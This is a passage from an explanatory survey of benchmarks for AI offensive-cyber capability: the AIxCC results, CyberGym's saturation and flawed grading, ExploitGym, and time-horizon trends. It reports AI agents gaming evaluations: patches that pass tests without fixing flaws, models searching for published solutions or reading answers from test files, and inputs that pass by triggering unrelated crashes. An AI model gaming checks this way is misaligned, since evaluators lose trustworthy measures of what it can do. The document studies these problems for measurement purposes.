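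Patching depended much more on language models, and every team used them to write its patches. Patching is also harder to score, because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the flaw. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code the crashing inputs for the planted flaws. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but human reviewers found 20 of them (38%) wrong. Some patches for infinite loops, for example, stopped the loop after a fixed number of iterations.

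Reliability mattered at least as much as the choice of technique. Wireshark's challenges could fill about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably disabled the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, which scored little after the early phases. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Because some of the failures had nothing to do with the difficulty of the flaws, the final score is a poor guide to which system was best at finding them.

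### What changed between the rounds

The language models improved. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), early entrants relied more on traditional techniques because the models were not yet very capable, and the finalists' systems used much more AI. By the final, the teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. But at least four other things changed.

The teams had a year and $2 million each to improve their systems. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's technical report, also describes three unscored practice rounds. DARPA reports that the allowance for language models rose from $5,000 to $50,000 per team. Only the seven best teams remained, which should have made the average system better but cannot by itself have raised the pooled result, because removing a system from a pool cannot increase the number of flaws found.

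The code was also different. Of the five semifinal projects, only Apache Tika returned among the scored projects in the final. According to a post on an Openwall mailing list (2024), the semifinal systems had struggled with the Linux kernel but found many of the flaws in Nginx. Dropping the kernel, a very large and difficult project, could raise the success rate even if no system improved.

Finally, the organisers changed the tasks. In the final, 30 of the 63 flaws lay in code changes that the systems could inspect, so for these they had to search between 163 and 1,407 altered lines rather than a whole project. Carney's slides list this kind of task only for the final. Every project in the final also came in the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which spared the teams much of the work of adapting their systems to each one. The patching rates are hard to compare too, because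 the rules changed. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could count, while in the final it could earn points for patching a flaw that only another team had proved.

The published results don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the 49-point rise. Isolating the effect of the models would require running the 2024 systems on the 2025 flaws, or the 2025 systems with 2024 models. Better models surely account for part of the rise, particularly in Java, where fuzzing did badly. But the fuzzing experiment suggests that easier targets may account for much of it.

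### Planted flaws and real ones

The 63 planted flaws were not 63 independent tests, because 12 were in Wireshark and five in another project were the same mistake repeated within one function. A few were backdoors that no programmer would leave by accident, marked with the word "flag" as in a hacking puzzle. Lbath and colleagues therefore classify results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence, not evidence of what a system can do on real software.

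In the final, the teams also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA first reported 18, 12 of them in Java, and said that the teams had supplied patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects, with 12 patched. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The teams had to modify their systems first, partly to find real flaws rather than planted ones.

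### What two points imply for 2026

If the two rounds had been perfectly comparable, a forecaster in August 2025 would have had two measurements of the share of flaws found, 37% and 86%, and a choice of curves to fit them. A straight line rises by 49 points a year and reaches 100% in late November 2025. It also gives impossible values of 135% for August 2026 and −12% for August 2023.

A logistic curve is S-shaped and never reaches 100%. On this curve, the ratio of flaws found to flaws missed grows by a constant factor each year. The ratio rose about tenfold, from about 0.59 in 2024 to about 6 in 2025. Another tenfold increase would bring it to about 60 in August 2026, which means finding 98% of the flaws.

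But a logistic curve can level off below 100%. These methods may be unable to find some flaws, and the finalists and the fuzzer all missed the same seven of the final's 63. If the ceiling is 90%, a logistic curve through the 2024 and 2025 results hardly rises after 2025.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 37% | 86% | 110% | 135% |
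| Logistic curve, ceiling 100% | 37% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 90% | 37% | 86% | 89% | 90% |

All three curves fit the data perfectly because each has two adjustable numbers and there are only two points to match, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one over another. The straight line can be ruled out only because it predicts more than 100%. The two logistic curves look similar on a chart, but one implies that the system misses about 2% of flaws and the other 10%, a large difference for anyone relying on it. The forecast also depends on the denominator. With 77% as the second measurement, the first logistic curve predicts 95% for August 2026, which triples the predicted share of missed flaws.

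AIxCC held no third round that could have shown which logistic curve was right. The nearest substitute is *FuzzingBrain V2*, which tested a new system on the final's 40 C flaws, using Claude models from late 2025. The system found 36 flaws, or 90%, compared with 29 for Team Atlanta's system in the contest and 14 for the new system's predecessor. Claude Code found 26 with up to two hours of human guidance per challenge. However, the researchers told the new system which harness and sanitizer to use for each flaw, and left out the Java flaws, on which fuzzing had done worst. A 90% result under those conditions is compatible with either curve.

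## CyberGym: a benchmark that rose from 20% towards its ceiling

The AI Cyber Challenge gave two measurements on different code. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has given a longer series on one fixed set of 1,507 tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in June 2025, when the best model passed 17.9% of the tasks. By late August 2026 the highest published score was 97%. Better models account for most of the rise to about 84%. Scores above that come from systems that security companies and university teams built around the models. The benchmark's check also accepts some wrong answers.

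### How CyberGym works

Every task is a flaw that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in one of 188 open-source projects and that the developers have since fixed. The flaws date from 2017 to April 2025. For each one, OSS-Fuzz had stored an input that crashes the program. Wang and colleagues ran that input on successive versions of the code until they found the first change that stopped the crash, and treated that change as the patch. GPT-4.1 then turned the developers' note on the patch into a short description of the flaw.

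The agent receives this description, the source code from just before the patch, and a runnable copy of the flawed program. The median description has 24 words, and the median codebase has about 387,000 lines. One description named the function that reads a certain image format and stated that the flaw appears when one part of the file is too short. The agent searched for the function, found a sample image among the project's test files, and altered it until the program crashed.

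An agent can test inputs on the flawed program and revise them. The benchmark then runs the input the agent submits on both the flawed and the patched versions. The input passes if it crashes only the flawed version. The reasoning is that if the patch stops the crash, the flaw it fixed must have caused the crash.

The main task is therefore to reproduce a known flaw rather than discover one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 passed about 9.4% of the tasks when given a description of the flaw and 3.5% with the code alone. Quoted CyberGym scores almost always refer to the version with the description, so a score of 97% does not mean that a system finds 97% of the flaws in a program.

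The project uncovered 34 zero-days. During the tests, agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired version of the program. Of these, 35 still crashed the newest version, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown flaws that had existed for at least 969 days on average. The researchers confirmed the other 25 flaws after running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, without any descriptions, on the newest versions of 431 projects. GPT-5 found 22 of the 25 in a search that covered 1,748 programs, but it is unknown how many flaws it missed.

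### The scores

The first top score came from Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, with the model's extended reasoning switched off to save money. Anthropic tested its later models itself. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym* lists the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *CyberGym*, a web page of notes on Anthropic's system card, records one attempt per task for the last three of these models. The leaderboard figures for August 2026 come from *Ranked First on CyberGym*, a post by TrendAI, the security company whose AESIR system holds first place. The newest result is from Ding and Wu's *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), which tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

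| Date | Model or system | Scaffold | Attempts per task | Run by | Score | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 1 | Berkeley | 17.9% | −1.52 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's own | Presumably 1 | Anthropic | 28.9% | −0.90 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 1 | Anthropic | 50.6% | 0.02 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | 1 | Anthropic | 66.6% | 0.69 |
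| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | 1 | Anthropic | 83.1% | 1.59 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | 83.8% | 1.64 |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI | 84.5% | 1.70 |
| August 2026 | Sangfor AI | Sangfor's own | Not stated | Sangfor | 93.2% | 2.62 |
| August 2026 | AESIR (seven models) | TrendAI's own | Many | TrendAI | 97.0% | 3.48 |
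| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 1 | Ding and Wu | 85.3% | 1.76 |

From April 2026 on, the four individual models scored between 83.1% and 85.3%. With 1,507 tasks, chance alone can move such a score by about two points either way, so these results do not show which model is best.

Nearly all the scores come from the companies that built the systems. LLM Stats, which collects benchmark results, had seven CyberGym scores in June 2026, all self-reported. According to a note in the Japanese version of TrendAI's post, *CyberGymリーダーボードで首位*, teams evaluate themselves and Berkeley did not run AESIR, although the English version calls the leaderboard "an independent submission system".

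The scaffold and the settings can matter as much as the model. Wang and colleagues measured 22.0% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in OpenHands on a subset of 300 tasks, while Wizwand lists 39.4% for what looks like the same combination. Wizwand also lists 60.2% for GPT-5 at *medium* effort in another scaffold, SageAgent. More recently, the security company NSFOCUS reported 95.0% for GLM-5.3 in its own scaffold, about ten points more than the model scored in Claude Code.

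### Why percentage points mislead

A ten-point gain means much more near either end of the scale than in the middle. A model that goes from 45% to 55% solves about a fifth more tasks. One that goes from 1% to 11% solves eleven times as many, and one that goes from 89% to 99% fails on one-eleventh as many.

Log-odds allow for this. If p is the share of tasks passed, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of passes for every failure, and the log-odds are

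ln(p/(1 − p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Claude Sonnet 4's odds were 0.179/0.821 = 0.218, whose logarithm is −1.52. Mythos Preview's odds were 0.831/0.169 = 4.92, whose logarithm is 1.59.

Some gains that look small in percentage points are large in log-odds. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are 16.5 points apart, or 0.90 in log-odds. Sangfor and AESIR are only 3.8 points apart, but almost as far apart in log-odds, at 0.86. In each pair, the better system failed on about half as many tasks as the other, or fewer.

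The forecast also depends on the choice of scale. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the best score rose by about 6.5 percentage points a month, and a straight line through those two results passes 100% before the end of June 2026. In log-odds, the rise was about 0.31 a month, which predicts a score of about 95% for late August. That score is possible, but the prediction was still too optimistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5%. AESIR reached 97%, but its method differed from that of the results that set the trend, which came from single models making single attempts.

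Log-odds have a weakness too, because they magnify small errors near the top of the scale. Moving from 97% to 98% adds 0.42, ten times as much as moving from 50% to 51%, so at 97%, 15 wrongly graded tasks would look like substantial progress. The formula also treats 100% as the ceiling, which is wrong if some tasks are impossible to solve legitimately.

### What more attempts do to a score

If Claude Sonnet 4 had an independent 17.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would solve 99.7% of the tasks within 30 attempts (1 − 0.821³⁰).

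The real effect is large but much smaller than that. *When AI Agents Learn to Hunt* (2026), a blog post, gives a success rate of about 67% with 30 attempts. The post lists this figure beside Sonnet 4's 17.9%, but it more likely belongs to Sonnet 4.5, which scored 28.9%. Either way, about a third of the tasks remained unsolved after 30 attempts, so the chance of success must differ greatly from task to task. Repeated attempts also help models discover new flaws. According to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*, Sonnet 4.5 found a new flaw in about 5% of single tries, but in more than a third of projects when Anthropic let it try repeatedly.

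Varying the scaffold helps too. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds that had similar individual scores, and 18.4% of the tasks were solved by at least one of them, nearly twice the best individual result.

AESIR takes this much further. It uses seven models from four companies, and TrendAI developed it over 60 rounds, which cost about $6,000 in model fees. The system stores every input that works and reuses it on related tasks. About 30% of its solutions involved no language model, partly because a fuzzer that starts from a stored input for a similar flaw can often solve a task in a minute. TrendAI concludes that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results, in which one change of model added 16.5 points. AESIR also appears to have learned from the tasks it was scored on, so its 97% score is a poor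 guide to how it would do on flaws it hasn't encountered.

### Contamination

Contamination means a model has seen the answers, or something close to them, before or during the test. It is a worry here because the flaws and their patches were public before CyberGym existed.

Wang and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before a model's training data ended with those disclosed afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 11.9% of the older tasks and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 passed 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the differences for the four models tested was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the newer groups contained only 88 to 142 tasks, too few to distinguish even GPT-4.1's two-fifths drop from chance. CyberGym also has no flaws disclosed after April 2025, so nobody can repeat the comparison for models trained on later data, and it gives little reassurance about the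 high scores of 2026.

A model with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, an older benchmark. It is unclear how common cheating is in CyberGym runs. Ding and Wu switched off the tools for searching and reading the web, and GLM-5.3 still passed 85.3%, so that score does not depend on those tools.

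### Flawed tasks and wrong answers that pass

Ding and Wu were mainly interested in the check. The repaired version of a program may contain several fixes, so an input can pass by triggering a flaw other than the target one, if that flaw was also fixed. In one task, the target flaw was in the code that reads a certain kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed another part of the font software, but it passed because the repaired version included an unrelated fix for that part.

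For each of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes, Ding and Wu compared the crash with the one that OSS-Fuzz had recorded. They judged that 89 of the crashes came from a different flaw, and they had too little evidence to decide on another 10. Counting all 99 as failures lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%. That is a drop of 0.45 in log-odds, half the gap between the scores of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

They also examined all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 (22.4%). The two largest groups can distort the score in opposite directions:

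| Condition of the task | Tasks | GLM-5.3's pass rate | Passes that triggered a different flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 3.7% |
| Repaired version still contains a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 12.9% |
| Description and patch concern a different flaw from the recorded crash | 110 | 63.6% | 40.0% |

In the group of 205, an agent can do what the description asks and still fail, because its input crashes both versions. In the group of 110, an agent that follows the description may trigger the wrong flaw and still pass. Wang and colleagues had checked 300 tasks by hand and put the precision of their filtering at 96%, but they were checking whether the descriptions were informative, not whether every part of a task concerned the same flaw.

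These judgements are uncertain. A language model made most of them by reading code, and people resolved cases where two rounds of its labels disagreed. A blind review overturned two of the labels on 90 tasks where the rounds had agreed. Nobody has independently checked the verdicts on GLM-5.3's answers.

GLM-5.3 passed 234 of the 338 flawed tasks, so those tasks don't cap the score at around 78%. AESIR failed only about 47 tasks, so it must have passed at least 63 of the 110 whose description concerns a different flaw. Scores can approach 100%, but near the top they increasingly measure the ability to satisfy the check. A lead of two or three points on the leaderboard is smaller than the 6.6 points that GLM-5.3 lost when Ding and Wu applied the stricter standard.

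### Cybench and the harder successors

Scores had already reached the ceiling of an earlier benchmark, Cybench, which consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions. According to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), the best score rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mythos Preview in two years. Anthropic had called the benchmark saturated before that, in its system card for Opus 4.6. AISI's task suite has also become too easy for the best models.

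Berkeley researchers have since helped to build two harder tests, partly from the same flaws. In CyberGym-E2E, by Shi and colleagues, the agent gets no description of the flaw. It has to find one, produce an input that triggers a crash and write a patch, which is checked with the project's own tests to make sure it hasn't broken anything. If a step fails, the agent can try again until it has spent a fixed budget of money or time. Agents were good at writing patches but struggled to find and trigger flaws, which lowered their overall results.

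The other successor, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), tests exploitation on 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn that input into an attack that runs code without permission. Each target contains a secret value that the agent can obtain only through such an attack. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the attack used an easier flaw or copied a published exploit, a check that CyberGym lacks.

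In the first tests, agents had two hours per task and the standard defences were off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%), GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15 (1.7%). However, GPT-5.5 exploited more kernel flaws than Mythos Preview, 22 against 12. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per working exploit counting failed attempts, compared with about $420 per working exploit for GPT-5.4. Turning the defences on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero.

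ExploitGym also shows that similar gains in percentage points can mean very different gains in odds. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 15.8 points on ExploitGym and 16.5 points on CyberGym, but its odds of success were 12 times those of Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym and 2.5 times on CyberGym. Someone who followed only CyberGym would have seen steady progress in early 2026 and missed that working exploits had gone from rare to fairly common.

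Scores on the new test soon rose further. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), an August survey, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 25% with the two-hour limit and 35% with six hours.

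## Time horizons: measuring capability by the length of tasks

CyberGym stopped distinguishing between the best models once their scores neared its maximum. A time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, has no maximum. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure for software work in March 2025. A few months later, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Sean Peters, 2025) applied it to hacking tasks, and the Australian group Lyptus Research and the UK's AISI followed with their own studies. Their estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. By May 2026, the strongest models could complete almost all the tasks in AISI's set.

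### From task times to a horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, or 40 minutes. For the tasks that lack reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates.

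Next, METR gives the AI agent six independent runs at each task and checks the results for cheating. This produces a list of successes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR fits a logistic curve to the list:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time in minutes, P(t) is the model's probability of success, θ is the model's ability, and a determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As Peters explains, the formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers invented to compare students who had answered different questions. METR's main idea was to measure a task's difficulty by the time it takes a human.

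The last step is to read off the horizon. The probability is 50% when log₂ t equals θ, so the 50% horizon is h₅₀ = 2^θ. For 80%, a(θ − log₂ t) has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39, so

h₈₀ = h₅₀ / 2^(1.39/a).

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

| Human time | Successes | Success rate | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 16 of 20 | 80% | 1.39 |
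| 1 hour | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% | −1.39 |

The odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so the log-odds fall by 0.69, which is the value of a. The 50% horizon is one hour and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A steeper curve with the same 50% horizon and an a of 1.39 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Real results are less regular than this, so the fitted curve only approximates them.

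METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a one-hour horizon may work for much less than an hour. Models can also complete some tasks longer than their horizon, and the one in the example would complete a 16-hour task about 6% of the time. A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

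### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a trend, researchers take the models that were the best available when they came out and plot their horizons against their release dates. They then fit an exponential curve,

h(m) = h₀ × 2^(m/d),

where m is the number of months since the first model and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope 1/d.

If three models released six months apart have horizons of 15, 30 and 60 minutes, the doubling time is six months. If the last horizon were 120 minutes instead, the best-fitting doubling time would be four months. The newest models therefore strongly influence the trend, and they are also the hardest to measure because long tasks are scarce.

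Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every expert took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

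An error that grows with the length of the task does change the estimated doubling time. If testers give the longest tasks to their fastest people, a task that would take a typical expert ten times as long as another might appear to take only eight times as long. A true doubling time of 5 months would then look like 5.5 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data.

### Peters and the six-minute horizon

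Peters, a software engineer, ran his study as a hobby project and paid for it himself. He combined five benchmarks with 552 tasks in total:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time | Type of task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Completing or choosing terminal commands |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Turning a request in English into a command |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Hacking puzzles for beginners |
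| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Puzzles from university competitions |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Puzzles from international competitions |

The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes. Across seven models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the horizon doubled about every five months.

Only Cybench came with real human times, which were those of the first team to solve each puzzle in the original competition. Peters used these times as a guide when estimating the other puzzles. He timed himself on some of the shortest tasks and estimated the rest, with help from an AI model for most of them. The winning teams were much faster than an ordinary professional would be. If a puzzle takes a typical expert an hour and the best team ten minutes, it counts as a ten-minute task when a model solves it. Peters agreed with a commenter that this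 could explain much of the gap between his six-minute horizon and the horizon of about an hour that METR had found for software.

Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 25 times on the puzzles. OpenAI's small o4-mini did slightly better than its larger o3, which Peters put down to chance. He also caught models looking up published solutions several times before he restricted their internet access.

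In November 2025 Peters and Jack Payne set out plans for a better study, with several runs per task and times from a security professional. They also wanted tasks based on real vulnerabilities, because all the longer tasks in the first study had been competition puzzles. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to the founding of Lyptus Research.

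### Lyptus and the effect of a larger budget

Lyptus tested models on 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens per task, the best models were GPT-5.3 Codex, with a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 3.2 hours. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter, notes that both were above the two trend lines.

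The recent doubling time of 5.7 months looks like a confirmation of Peters's five months, but the two estimates cover different periods. Peters's trend started in 2019, and over that longer period Lyptus found 9.8 months. The disagreement seems to lie mainly in the old models. A curve that reaches six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months puts GPT-2, in November 2019, at about a thirtieth of a second. That is far shorter than any task Peters used. Lyptus put GPT-2 at 30 seconds, almost a thousand times higher. When a model fails nearly everything, its horizon depends mostly on the shape of the curve beyond the shortest task, and an old model at the far end of the chart can then change the whole trend. (The newer horizons differ too, so joining Peters's six minutes to Lyptus's three hours would greatly exaggerate the speed of progress.)

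Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens instead of two million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a gain that size would take about ten months. Lyptus took this as a sign that it was still underestimating the rate of progress. The result shows that the two-million-token figure understates what the model can do. To show that progress is faster than one doubling every 5.7 months, however, Lyptus would need to know that older models gain less from a larger budget.

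Part of the increase may also come from second attempts. According to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, the researchers got the higher figure by rerunning the failed tasks with the larger budget. That gives the model another chance at tasks it failed by bad luck, while its lucky successes still count. On the example curve above, if attempts were independent, a second try at the *same* budget would raise a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours. The real effect must be smaller, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, but it probably isn't zero.

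### AISI's two estimates

AISI measures an 80% horizon, which is a stricter standard than Lyptus's 50%. On the example curve, Lyptus's 3.2 hours would become 48 minutes. In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, using up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, for example.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives two successive estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles. AISI estimated eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, with the second estimate counting from the appearance of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. AISI calls this an acceleration, but it doesn't give the period that the first estimate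 covered, so some of the change could come from a different starting date.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimates have several weaknesses, most of which AISI points out itself:

- **Long tasks.** Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. A different six might easily have been harder or easier for the models.
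- **Human times.** AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. Few people attempted the six longest tasks. If experts overestimate long tasks in particular, the trend will look too fast.
- **Few models.** Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is reassuring about the choice of models, but every one of these fits uses the same tasks and the same human times, so it can't reveal errors in those.
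- **The token limit.** AISI caps the budget to keep results comparable over time. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and performance would probably improve beyond that.

A fixed budget could affect the trend as well as the level. AISI found that recent models benefit more than older ones from a larger budget. If that also holds for these tasks, a fixed limit lowers the newest models' results the most and makes the doubling time look longer than it is. Lyptus's result lacked this evidence, although AISI's comes from a different kind of test.

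### When a model solves everything

Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and on the remaining one once AISI removed the limit.

A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%, so estimating it from the data requires some failures. In the formula above, each success makes a higher θ more plausible, and only failures make it less plausible. If a model never fails, the fit keeps improving as θ increases, so there is no best value. The estimated horizon is then infinite, or a number that depends on the analyst's other assumptions.

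Six long tasks are also too few to distinguish reliably between very different horizons, even if a model solves them all. Suppose each task takes ten hours. A model with an 80% chance on each has an 80% horizon of ten hours, and it will solve all six 26% of the time. A model with a 99% chance on each will solve all six 94% of the time, and on the example curve its 80% horizon would be about 250 hours. Repeating the same six tasks helps very little, because it doesn't show how the model would do on other long tasks.

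AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that horizons cannot be calculated. The limit makes horizons measurable by causing models to fail at tasks they could otherwise complete. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but the result partly measures how efficiently they use tokens. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview failed too few tasks for a precise estimate, and the upper end of its error bar is very high.

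METR has had the same trouble with software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But by March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that the choice of analysis mattered more as models approached the top of the new set. Correcting one mistake in regularisation, a part of the fit that discourages extreme values, cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

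*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on these tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the rates METR's data showed. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

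### How the cyber and software trends compare

AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's software data, using the same 80% standard and a similar period, and got 4.2 months. Including Mythos Preview lowered it to 4.0 months.

| Study | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
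| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | Not stated | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The three estimates that begin in 2024 agree fairly well, at 4.2 to 5.7 months. They are not independent, because the studies tested many of the same models and METR's software tasks include some on cybersecurity. Still, the agreement suggests that the rapid growth isn't limited to one organisation's tasks.

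The standard curve also assumes that equal multiples of time mean equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

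Nobody seems to have done this for the cyber tasks. If they follow the same pattern, part of the fast growth in the cyber horizon could come from models crossing an easy range of task lengths, with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in the middle of it. Growth should then have slowed once models got past half an hour, but it sped up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Measurements after May 2026

Neither AISI nor Lyptus appears to have published a new cyber horizon since then. In July AISI reported plain success rates on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and the same token limit, to measure how far behind open-weight models were. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Lyptus had previously estimated a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5. This kind of comparison doesn't require human completion times, and it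 works as long as both models still fail some tasks.

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. New and harder benchmarks can be added as models saturate the old ones, so the index could still distinguish between models that had nearly perfect scores on CyberGym. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This supports AISI's finding that both models were above trend, but it isn't fully independent evidence because the index includes AISI's own puzzles and simulated networks. Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploitation, and the best models had saturated every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for discovering flaws in source code.

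METR resumed its software measurements with longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

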